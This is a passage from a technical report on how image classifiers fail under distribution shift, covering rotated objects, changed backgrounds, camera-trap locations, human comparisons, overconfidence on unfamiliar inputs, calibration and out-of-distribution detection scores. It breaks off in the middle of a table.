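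Whether a generative classifier avoids the spurious feature also depends on the data. The researchers compared a simple generative classifier with logistic regression on their artificial data. When the core feature varied little within each class, the generative classifier put almost no weight on the spurious feature after as few as 16 training examples. When they made the core feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression, both on the training distribution and on the exceptions. Generative classifiers appear to give the most weight to whichever feature is most consistently associated with the label, which is often, but not always, the core feature.

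In the cow-and-camel example, a perfect generative model of the training pictures would put grass behind 95% of its cows and give 10% of them a misleading shape. Bayes' rule would then give the same odds as in the table, and the cow on sand would still be classified as a camel, with a probability of 68%.

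## Which changes to an image break recognition, and by how much

To measure how much one change to an image reduces a classifier's accuracy, an experimenter has to keep the rest of the image the same. Two photographs rarely differ in only one way. A photograph of an overturned school bus, for example, will usually also differ from one of an upright bus in lighting, surroundings and distance from the camera. Researchers have used computer graphics, fixed cameras and image editing to isolate single changes, though each method gives up some realism or some control.

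### Turning an object

In their 2018 experiment, Alcorn and colleagues used computer graphics to test Inception-v3, which labelled a median of only 3% of random views correctly. They bought about a hundred 3D models, kept the 30 best, and rendered each object in different poses against a plain grey background, without changing its shape or surface. The network correctly labelled 83% of the renderings that showed objects in ordinary views, compared with 77% of ImageNet photographs. The artificial look of the pictures therefore can't explain its low accuracy on random views.

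The 3% figure reflects changes in each object's position in the frame and distance from the camera, as well as rotation, and the views that the network got right were mostly close-ups. Accuracy also varied by object, from about 50% on umbrellas to 26% on street signs, 3.5% on school buses and 0.3% on jeeps. The network misclassified only 4–5% of the football views, presumably because a football looks much the same from every side. Dimmer or brighter light made little difference, but accuracy was already too low to fall much further.

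One experiment tested single movements by starting from poses that the network labelled correctly and changing one setting at a time. The smallest change that produced a wrong label was typically a tilt of 8 to 10 degrees, or a sideways shift of two pixels. The starting poses came from the random search, so many may already have been close to poses that the network mislabels.

Other networks fail on the same views. Alcorn and colleagues took poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence and tested two other ImageNet classifiers on them. AlexNet mislabelled a median of 99.9% of the poses, and ResNet-50 a median of 99.4%. But AlexNet also mislabelled 99.7% of random poses of these objects, so the poses that had fooled Inception-v3 were barely harder for AlexNet than random ones.

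The result for an object detector, which locates and classifies the objects in a picture, is better evidence. YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different collection of photographs, correctly labelled 81% of the poses that Inception-v3 had got right but only 24.5% of those Inception-v3 had got wrong. The test used 13 objects that YOLOv3 recognised well in ordinary views. The detector did worst on large vehicles, correctly labelling 0.3% of the difficult school bus poses, 1% of the moving vans and 2% of the trailer trucks, compared with 67% of the umbrellas.

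The overturned bus from the start of the report was a real photograph. Alcorn and colleagues show that Inception-v3 labelled it a snowplow with 92% confidence. They also collected 150 photographs that the network mislabelled and recreated each one with a 3D model in the same pose. The network mislabelled 98.3% of the recreations when the photograph showed an unusual view, compared with about 55% when it looked like an ordinary ImageNet picture. This difference suggests that the unusual pose caused many of the errors on the real photographs.

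Training on unusual poses helped only with the objects used in training. After the researchers expanded AlexNet's training set with images of the 30 objects in poses that had been misclassified, its median error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven new objects from the same classes, the error was still 89.2%. The researchers suspect that 30 objects were too few, because the network could tell them apart by details specific to each object.

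### Newer networks and real viewpoints

*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) tested 38 newer networks and separated the effect of rotation from that of distance. The study rendered 17 objects, turned each around one axis at a time, and kept only objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when nearly upright. Accuracy was on average 29.5 percentage points lower for rotated views than for nearly upright ones. The best network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, lost 14.5 points and the worst lost 45.5. Noisy Student had trained on 300 million pictures in addition to ImageNet.

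Accuracy was lowest when the object had turned by about 90 degrees. Most networks lost slightly less accuracy when the object turned within the plane of the picture, like a clock hand, than when it turned in depth. The best network made some mistakes that a person would probably make too, such as naming the wrong species of shark when a hammerhead's head was hidden. It also made mistakes that a person probably would not, such as taking a tank for a shield and, in many poses, a bicycle for a unicycle.

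The same experiments show how changes combine. When Abbas and Deny turned the objects around all three axes and also changed their size, even the best network was right only 75% of the time. For most networks, a simple rule predicted the result well:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{rotated and resized}) \approx P(\text{correct}\mid\text{rotated})\times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{resized})$$

By this rule, the accuracies multiply, so a network that is right 80% of the time under each of two changes alone will be right 64% of the time under both. Tests that change one property at a time will therefore underestimate the errors in scenes where several things are unusual.

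Abbas and Deny tested networks on real everyday objects, using frames from videos that people had filmed while walking around them. Accuracy was on average only 5.2 points lower than on photographs of the same classes in their usual views, and four networks trained on very large collections lost almost nothing. This test contains fewer extreme views than the renderings, because people who walk around a chair, for example, don't film it from below. By 2022, ordinary changes of viewpoint were a modest problem, at least for the best networks, but extreme poses still caused many errors.

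### Moving the camera to a new place

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with the cow on the beach from the previous section's calculation. A commercial labelling service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow".

To measure the effect of place, the researchers used pictures from camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to take pictures when triggered by heat or movement. Nobody aims the camera at the animal, and the background hardly changes between pictures. The dataset has 57,868 pictures of 15 kinds of animal from 20 locations in the American Southwest. The researchers trained Inception-v3 on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on pictures taken at those locations on other days and on pictures from nine new locations.

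| Input to the classifier | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Whole picture, most confident frame of a sequence | 17.7% | 34.5% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped picture, most confident frame of a sequence | 7.1% | 15.8% |

Error roughly doubled at new locations in every row. Cropping out most of the background more than halved the error at both familiar and new locations, but error was still about twice as high at new ones, so background alone can't explain the increase. Some of the increase probably comes from the lighting, the camera and the angle at which animals pass, which all change with the location. The mix of species is an unlikely cause because it was similar in the two sets of locations.

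Using four times as many training pictures from each location raised accuracy at new locations by less than three percentage points. Beery and colleagues fitted curves to the results for each species and estimate that the classifier needed 10,000 examples to reach the same error rate at new locations as it did with 500 at familiar ones. This factor of 20 is rough because the individual species scatter widely around the curves. They expect the gap to narrow with many more than ten training locations.

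Finding an animal seems to transfer to new places better than naming it. The researchers also trained an object detector and scored it on whether its boxes overlapped the animals closely enough. Its score fell from about 77 out of 100 at familiar locations to about 71 at new ones. When they counted only its most confident frame from each sequence, the two scores were almost equal, at around 85.

*WildIng* (2026) pairs the dataset with pictures from the African savanna, a much larger change of location.

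### Swapping only the background

Image editing can change the background without changing the light on the object or the angle of the camera. *Noise or Signal* (2020) does this with ImageNet-9, a simplified version of ImageNet. In one set of test pictures, called Mixed-Same, each object appears on a background from another picture of its own class. In a second set, Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a randomly chosen class and so gives no information about the label. The measure is the difference in accuracy:

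$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}$$

Both sets contain objects pasted onto new backgrounds, so any damage from the cutting and pasting affects both and largely cancels out in the gap between them. The study also found that classifiers could label pictures from the background alone, with the object removed, but the gap better measures how much a classifier loses when the background stops helping.

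The background affects better networks differently from weaker ones. Abbas and Deny compared pictures in which only the object had turned with pictures in which the background had turned with it. Weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright, apparently because they relied on it for clues. The best networks did better when both had turned, and also improved when the researchers removed natural backgrounds. Abbas and Deny conclude that a mismatch between the object and its surroundings made recognition harder for these networks.

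A blank background can also affect a classifier's score, because few training photographs have one. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of how recognition declines with semantic distance, cuts out each object and pastes it onto separate backgrounds of black, white and random noise with more coarse variation than fine detail. If a classifier does about equally well on all three, its score probably reflects the object rather than the background.

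### Blur, noise and other damage

Damage to the image is the easiest change to isolate, because software can damage an existing test picture without changing anything else. The standard test, ImageNet-C (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet test pictures, each at five strengths. The damage includes noise, blur, artificial fog and heavy compression. The brightened pictures in the first section were a small test of the same kind.

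Networks have become much better at recognizing distorted images. Abbas and Deny cite a 2021 study by Geirhos and others, which found that very large networks were closing the gap with people on 17 kinds of distortion. They point out that most of these distortions affect texture but not the picture's overall structure, whereas turning an object changes its whole outline. Progress on blur and noise is therefore weak evidence that networks have improved at recognizing objects in unusual poses.

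The improvement may also have a less impressive explanation. Photographs on the web are often blurred, noisy or compressed, so a network trained on billions of them has probably seen these kinds of damage before. ImageNet-C would then no longer test such networks on unfamiliar inputs. *LAION-C* (2025) introduces a successor designed to be unfamiliar to models trained at web scale, and also reports tests of people in a vision laboratory for comparison.

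### New photographs of the same things

Accuracy can fall even when nobody changes the images on purpose. In 2019, Recht and colleagues published ImageNetV2, a new set of test pictures for the ImageNet classes, collected in much the same way as the originals. Most of its pictures show objects in their usual views. When Abbas and Deny tested their networks on ten classes, accuracy was on average 10.4 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. This figure is rough because it covers only ten classes, but it is about twice the loss from filming objects while walking around them.

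One explanation is that researchers have spent years choosing and adjusting networks according to their scores on the original test pictures. The statistical guarantee from the first section does not cover test pictures used in this way. The new pictures may also be slightly harder, despite the similar procedure. The two explanations imply different levels of trust in the old scores, but either could cause a drop without any visible change in the kind of picture.

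A drop of this size affects how to interpret results on ObjectNet, the best-known test that changes several things at once. Barbu and colleagues created it in 2019 from photographs of household objects in varied positions and rooms. Its licence forbids using it for training. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet, and those classes contain 18,574 ObjectNet pictures. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), leading classifiers scored about 40–45% lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. If new pictures alone can lower accuracy by around ten points, some of that drop is not due to unusual angles or rooms.

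Clutter may explain another part of the drop. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis of the test, objects that Barbu and colleagues gave whole cluttered scenes to classifiers designed to name a single object, so a classifier that names the lamp next to the teapot is marked wrong. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) repeats the objection and suggests that this mismatch could account for the whole drop. The camera-trap results partly support this argument, since cropping to the animal more than halved the errors. But even with cropping, the error doubled at new locations, so clutter may well not be the whole explanation for ObjectNet either. The rotation experiments avoid both problems because they compare an object with itself.

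### People and machines on the same pictures

If people also fail on some of these pictures, it would be unfair to call those failures a weakness of machines. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 kinds of object without a background, each in an upright pose and in rotated poses. For every object they chose one rotated pose that Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 labelled correctly and, where they could find one, another that it got wrong. Including the upright poses, this gave them 147 pictures.

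Each question offered two labels, the correct one and a wrong one that was plausible according to EfficientNet's output, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 24 human participants first saw each picture briefly, half of them for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. A flickering checkerboard followed, to interrupt further processing of the image. Afterwards they saw the same pictures with no time limit and took 2 seconds on average to answer.

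The researchers gave the same questions to five image classifiers and seven vision-language models (VLMs), which are trained on images and text together. Most of the VLMs can also answer questions about a picture.

| Who or what answered | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
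| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With no time limit, people did as well on rotated objects as on upright ones, while the classifiers lost more than 30 percentage points. Guessing gives 50%, so a classifier that recognised about a third of the objects and guessed the rest would score 67%. The classifiers scored 91% to 100% on objects turned by only 10 degrees, so the artificial look of the pictures was not the main problem.

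However, nearly half the rotated pictures were included because a network had failed on them, which biases the comparison against the classifiers. On the other rotated pictures, the five classifiers averaged 80%, and people still scored close to 100%. Ollikka and colleagues put EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses at 14.5%. If the rotated pictures had contained failures at that rate, the classifiers would have averaged about 76%, and the gap with people would still have been large, at about 23 points instead of 32.

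### What the time limit suggests about human vision

People also fail to recognise objects from unfamiliar views, but mostly when they get only a very brief glance. At 40 milliseconds, people were about as inaccurate as the image classifiers on rotated objects, although they still recognised 90% of the upright ones. At 150 milliseconds, most of the difficulty had gone. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 2 metres in 150 milliseconds, so the extra processing is fast enough to help a driver.

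Comparing 40 with 150 milliseconds isolates the effect of viewing time better than the comparison with unlimited time, because nothing else in the procedure changed. In the untimed test, people had already seen each picture once, and the two labels were on the screen from the start. The researchers consider the earlier viewing unimportant, but some of the improvement from 88% to 99% could come from being able to check each label against the picture.

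Ollikka and colleagues list several ways the brain could use the extra time. For roughly the first 80 milliseconds, visual signals travel mostly from the early visual areas to the later ones. After that, the later areas begin to send signals back. The checkerboard may cut off this feedback when it appears after 40 milliseconds but leave time for some of it when it appears after 150. The brain may also need longer to accumulate evidence, because different kinds of detail arrive at different speeds. Eye movements and exchanges with other brain regions probably start too late to explain the gain between 40 and 150 milliseconds, though they could help afterwards.

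Older experiments also suggest that unfamiliar views need extra processing. In 1985, the psychologist Pierre Jolicoeur found that the time people took to name a sketch of an everyday object increased in proportion to how far it was rotated from upright. The five image classifiers can't spend longer on an unfamiliar view, because they process every picture in a single pass of fixed length.

It is tempting to conclude that an image classifier works like a person who gets only a glimpse. The individual errors suggest otherwise. Suppose two observers answer correctly with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of the pictures equal to

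$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

For the hurried people and the average classifier, with 69.8% and 67.1% correct, this comes to 57%. Error consistency measures how far the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds that level:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A value of 0 means the two observers agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 means they succeed and fail on exactly the same pictures. By this measure, the classifiers agreed with each other significantly more than they agreed with people. The classifiers' accuracy dropped from 80% to 54% on the poses that had fooled EfficientNet, while people did about equally well on both kinds of pose.

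The classifiers and people also made different mistakes. The classifiers labelled a rotated stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people who saw it briefly got it right. The classifiers could identify a jellyfish from the pattern on its body, but people who saw it for 40 milliseconds often mistook it for a lampshade, which has a similar shape and colour. The researchers conclude that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on detail. Their conclusion fits the elephant-textured cat in the previous section, but it rests on a handful of examples, and the experiment did not vary texture and structure separately.

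### Why the vision-language models differ so much

By 2024, at least one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, recognized rotated objects as well as people who had unlimited time. Ollikka and colleagues offer several possible reasons. VLMs that receive the two labels along with the picture can consider how well each one fits, as people can. Gemini may also have trained on more pictures, or on more rotated objects. Or it may have already seen these 3D models, which were available online, and that would make its result less impressive. Google has not published enough about Gemini's training to settle the question.

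Claude 3 Opus scored below chance on rotated objects. This may be partly because the researchers gave it two labels to choose from, counted any other answer as wrong, and picked tempting labels as the incorrect options. Changing the wording of the question also had a small effect, lowering Gemini's score from 95% to 91% on the poses that EfficientNet got wrong.

All of these models are now old. Newer tests suggest that VLMs are good at detecting that an object has been rotated but much worse at reasoning about the rotation. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested 12 models, which detected rotation with an average accuracy of 87.8%, and the strongest were nearly perfect. The models estimated the angle poorly, even in cases where a simple classifier could recover it from their internal activity. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) uses pictures whose meaning can change when they are turned upside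 down. Current VLMs could recognise the turned picture when shown it, but could not reliably predict from the original what it would show.

Neither study measures how often VLMs name rotated objects correctly, so their results can't update the scores in the table. But they make it less likely that today's models recognise an unfamiliar view by mentally turning it upright. Mental rotation is one possible explanation for why people in Jolicoeur's experiment took longer over sketches that were further from upright.

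## Why a classifier is often confident about unfamiliar inputs

Inception-v3 labelled the overturned school bus a snowplow with 92% confidence. The label was wrong, and the confidence gave no warning of the error. A car that received "snowplow, 30%" could slow down or rely more on another sensor, but "snowplow, 92%" looks like an ordinary correct answer. A classifier could mislabel most unfamiliar pictures and still do little harm if its confidence in those labels were always low.

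### Why confidence can grow with distance

There is a mathematical reason to expect a large family of networks to be confident about unfamiliar inputs. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that almost any input, multiplied by a large enough number, will get a confidence as close to 100% as one likes.

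The name ReLU (rectified linear unit) refers to the rule from the first section, by which a unit outputs its sum if positive and zero otherwise. For any given input, some units are on and the rest are off. As long as that pattern of on and off stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

$$f_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

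Here $v_k$ holds the weights for class $k$ and $a_k$ is the constant. Inputs with the same pattern form a region with flat sides, and the weights and constants differ from one region to the next. A network has a finite number of units, so it has a finite number of regions.

Multiplying all the values of an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves the input outwards along a straight ray from the origin, the point where every value is zero. Each region is convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so the ray can't leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

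In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $j$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

Let $k$ be the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. As $\alpha$ increases, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$ while the constants stay the same, so its softmax probability tends to 1.

With two classes, a gap of $g$ between the scores gives a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-g})$, so a gap of 2 gives 88%. If we ignore the constants and make the input five times larger, the gap grows to 10 and the confidence rises to 99.995%. The larger input contains no new evidence for the class, since we multiplied every value by the same factor.

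A common correction for overconfidence is to divide all the logits by a fixed number, but the classifier will still be overconfident on inputs that are further out. Dividing by 10 shrinks the gap of 10 to 1 and lowers the confidence to 73%. For an input ten times further out, the confidence is 99.995% again.

### What the theorem requires

The proof covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers and the usual pooling, if the units use ReLU or a close variant. It doesn't cover vision transformers, whose layers are not piecewise linear. It also requires that no two classes have exactly the same weights in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider almost certain in a normally trained network. "Almost any input" excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the highest score.

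The theorem's most important condition is that the input can grow without limit. Pixel values only run from 0 to 1, so a pixel at half brightness can at most double. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore does not directly apply to images. The theorem can't by itself explain why the classifier called the bus a snowplow, since that photograph had ordinary pixel values.

They also tested images within the permitted range. They took pictures of random noise and multiplied each by the smallest number that brought the network's confidence to 99.9%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median multiplier was 8.1. They then reduced every value above 1 to 1, which made the pictures valid again, and the network's confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of them. With a multiplier of 8.1, this sets nearly 88% of the values to the maximum, so most of these pictures were close to plain white,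 which a camera would rarely produce.

The confidence on ordinary pictures from other collections is more relevant. The table gives the average confidence of two CIFAR-10 networks, one with standard training and one also trained on noise. Only the pictures in the first row belong to CIFAR-10's ten classes, so a suitable confidence for the others would be about 10%.

| Input | Standard training | Training with added noise |
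|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Objects from other classes (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| Smoothed random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 100% | 11.2% |

The added training pushes the network to give all classes equal probability on noise pictures, including the most misleading variation of each that a search can find. This worked on noise and helped considerably with house numbers, but it changed almost nothing for pictures of classrooms and everyday objects. The network apparently learned to give low confidence to a kind of unfamiliar picture that doesn't include photographs sharing edges and textures with the training set.

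Some classifiers become less confident as inputs get further from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove this for radial basis function networks, which compare an input with stored training examples and respond less the further it is from all of them. Far from the data, every logit approaches zero, so each class gets about the same probability. High confidence far from the training data therefore results from the design of ReLU networks, and other designs can avoid it.

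### Images built to produce high confidence

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for pictures that people can't recognize but a classifier labels with high confidence. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes small random changes to a copy of a picture and keeps the copy if it scores higher than the best so far for some class. One version of the search changed individual pixels and produced pictures that resemble television static. The other changed a small formula that draws the picture, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeated patterns.

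A network that reads handwritten digits soon reached 99.99% confidence for every digit, whether it was shown static or patterns. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, its median confidence was only about 22%, although it reached 99% for 45 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. With patterns, its median confidence was 88% after 5,000 rounds.

Many of the patterns contain some feature of the class the network assigns to them. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" is a grid of buttons. When the researchers deleted some of the repeated elements, confidence often fell a little, so the extra copies had been raising it. A real remote control has a limited number of buttons, but training had not taught the network to treat too many buttons as evidence against a remote control.

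Nguyen and colleagues favor the explanation that a discriminative classifier learns only the boundaries between classes. Those boundaries divide up the space of all possible pictures, and the region labeled "starfish" may be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. A picture can therefore lie deep inside that region, far from any boundary, without resembling a starfish. Some of the patterns that fool one network also fool another. A second network with the same design but different random starting weights gave the same label to 64% of the patterns. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, about 20% transferred.

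Adding the fooling images to the training set as a separate class gave mixed results. The digit network was no harder to fool after 15 rounds of retraining. The ImageNet network's median confidence in newly evolved patterns fell from 88% to 12%, but it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, drawn with the same kind of formula, in the "fooling" class. It had evidently learned the style of pictures drawn this way, which would be little help with an unfamiliar photograph.

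These experiments show that a deliberate search can easily find meaningless images that a classifier labels with high confidence. They don't show how often a camera would capture such images by chance, because the search kept only the images with the highest confidence scores.

### Measuring whether confidence can be trusted

To judge confidence on pictures that do have a correct label, researchers measure calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ predictions into groups $B_1,\dots,B_S$ by confidence and averages the mismatch:

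$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_s) - \text{confidence}(B_s)\bigr|$$

If the predictions in one group have an average confidence of 90% and 70% of them are right, the mismatch is 20 percentage points, which the formula weights by the group's share of the predictions. The formula ignores the direction of the mismatch, so a classifier whose confidence is too low also gets a high ECE.

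*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) measured ECE on 80 damaged versions of each of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, made the way ImageNet-C was. It compared standard networks with networks that used several remedies. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number chosen on familiar held-out pictures. Dropout switches off random units and averages many passes through the network. An ensemble averages the outputs of separately trained networks, here ten. The table gives the median ECE across the damaged test sets and the level that the worst quarter exceeded, both in percentage points.

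| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter above | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

With every method, accuracy and calibration worsened as the damage increased. Temperature scaling worked well on undamaged pictures but much less well on badly damaged ones, because the temperature that suits familiar pictures is too low for unfamiliar ones. Ensembles held up best, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration on the more heavily damaged pictures, so the ensembles' advantage was not simply an effect of size.

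### Newer models and a different starting point

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older designs with ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, networks from the early 2020s that train on a much larger collection of images before ImageNet. The newer networks were too cautious on familiar ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt labelled 86.2% correctly, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 9.4 points, which implies an average confidence of roughly 77%.

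On ImageNetV2, the newer photographs of the same classes, ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older networks and fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer ones. The likely reason is that unfamiliar pictures raise confidence relative to accuracy in both groups, but the older networks start out overconfident and the newer ones underconfident. Suppose a newer network has 86% accuracy and 77% confidence on familiar pictures, and 76% accuracy and 74% confidence on new ones. The mismatch shrinks from 9 points to 2, even though confidence has fallen far less than accuracy.

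Temperature scaling can easily remove this initial underconfidence. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar pictures from 9.4 points to 1.6, but it raised EVA's ECE on heavily damaged pictures by 1.8 points at the second-strongest level of damage and by 3.4 points at the strongest. The underconfidence had been offsetting the effect of the damage.

The newer designs' advantage may also depend on how closely the training pictures resemble those seen in use. When Hekler and colleagues adapted the networks to photographs of skin lesions, ECE rose along with the error rate on damaged pictures, in both newer and older designs.

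*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison, of 420 models trained on eight tasks. It covers shifts that occur in practice, such as camera traps in new places and mammograms from a different scanner. Classifiers that started from large pretrained networks were clearly better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, and a further test indicated that this was due to the pretraining rather than the models' size. Averaging three such classifiers improved calibration further.

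They also found a way to improve temperature scaling. When choosing the temperature, they added some unrelated photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the familiar pictures. This made single networks better calibrated under every shift they tested, but often worse calibrated on familiar pictures. With ensembles, it tended to make calibration worse.

None of these methods solves the problem in general. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests large pretrained models for satellite images under simulated cloud. Under heavy cloud, temperature scaling did not help one model, whose expected calibration error (ECE) was 40.0 points before scaling and 40.3 after. Ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that represents its own uncertainty, roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy.

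### When outputs drift towards caution

If confidence always grew with unfamiliarity, it would at least be a useful signal in reverse. But it often falls. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become more unfamiliar, a network's outputs tend towards one constant answer, whatever the input. That constant is close to the best answer the network could give without seeing any input at all:

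$$f^* = \arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $y_i$ are the training labels. For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, $f^*$ gives each class its frequency in the training set. With ten equally common classes, that is 10% each.

The researchers tested this on eight datasets, mostly images, with several kinds of shift. They estimated how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's outputs were to the constant. Outputs shrinking can't explain all of this, because networks that predict a number with a margin of error predicted larger margins on unfamiliar inputs.

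Kang and colleagues trace the effect to the size of the signal inside the network. During training, the weights come to respond to a fairly small set of feature directions that the training pictures use. An unfamiliar picture lines up less well with these directions, so the signal gets weaker with each layer. By the end, the output depends mostly on the constants stored in the network. In the networks they examined, these constants alone produced outputs close to the class frequencies.

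They also report exceptions. Pictures deliberately altered to cause errors produced stronger signals than the originals, and outputs further from the constant. A network that estimates age from faces behaved as expected on blurred photographs, but on photographs with scattered noisy pixels its predictions moved away from the constant, towards older ages. The researchers suspect that the network responded to the rough texture as it would to wrinkles.

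### Which behaviour to expect

The two mechanisms are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Multiplying a picture by a constant strengthens the signal without changing its pattern. Blurring the picture or redrawing it as a sketch changes the pattern, so it activates fewer learned features. This suggests that confidence depends more on how strongly a picture activates features that favour one class than on how unusual the picture is.

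Dense fog, which weakens every edge, should therefore tend to lower confidence. A sharp photograph of a familiar object in a strange position still contains plenty of strong edges and textures, and if these favour a wrong class, confidence can stay high. This seems to explain the overturned bus and the fooling images, which the search had filled with features of one class. A shortcut has a similar effect, since the sand behind a cow on a beach is as clear as the sand behind a camel. This explanation is inferred from the proposed mechanisms, and Kang and colleagues say they can't yet predict when, or how far, outputs will move towards the constant.

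Even where the drift occurs, the network may remain fairly confident. In Hein and colleagues' table, the standard network's average confidence fell from 95% on familiar pictures to between 74% and 80% on photographs from other collections. Kang and colleagues would predict a fall, but these figures are still far above 10%. The constant itself can also be a confident answer. If 90% of the labels in a training set were "car", a network that had drifted all the way would label everything a car with 90% confidence.

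Even when a standard classifier's probabilities drift towards equal, it still outputs whichever class is slightly ahead. Kang and colleagues changed this by training a network to predict the reward for each possible action, which was +1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for no label. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one of them blindly is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the best answer to give regardless of the picture is no label. As the pictures became more unfamiliar, this network abstained more often, while a standard classifier that was also allowed to abstain almost never did.

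## Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs and their limits

Kang and colleagues had to train their network to abstain. Most methods for OOD detection take a finished classifier and add a check to it. The check gives each input a score. If the score is past a threshold, the system rejects the label or hands the input over, for example to a person or to software that relies on another sensor. *OpenOOD v1.5* writes the rule as

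$$G(x)=\begin{cases}\text{unfamiliar} & \text{if } S(x)\ge\lambda\\ \text{familiar} & \text{if } S(x)<\lambda\end{cases}$$

where $S(x)$ is the score and $\lambda$ is the threshold.

Engineers can set the threshold $\lambda$ without any unfamiliar pictures. They score familiar pictures that they kept out of training and choose $\lambda$ so that, say, 95% of them pass. The detector will then raise a false alarm on about 5% of familiar inputs, as long as the familiar inputs in use resemble the held-out pictures. The share of unfamiliar inputs it will catch is still unknown, because that depends on which ones it receives.

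### Three ways to compute a score

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed flagging an input when its maximum softmax probability (MSP) is low:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k p_k(x)$$

Classifiers are often confident about unfamiliar inputs, but a detector can still use confidence to flag them if it is usually lower than on familiar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. But if we pick one real digit and one noise image at random, the network is more confident in the digit about 90% of the time.

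Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced confidence with a quantity called energy, which they compute from the logits $z_k$:

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

High energy counts as a sign of unfamiliarity. The chicken and the fire hydrant from the first section show how the two scores differ:

| | Chicken | Fire hydrant |
|---|---|---|
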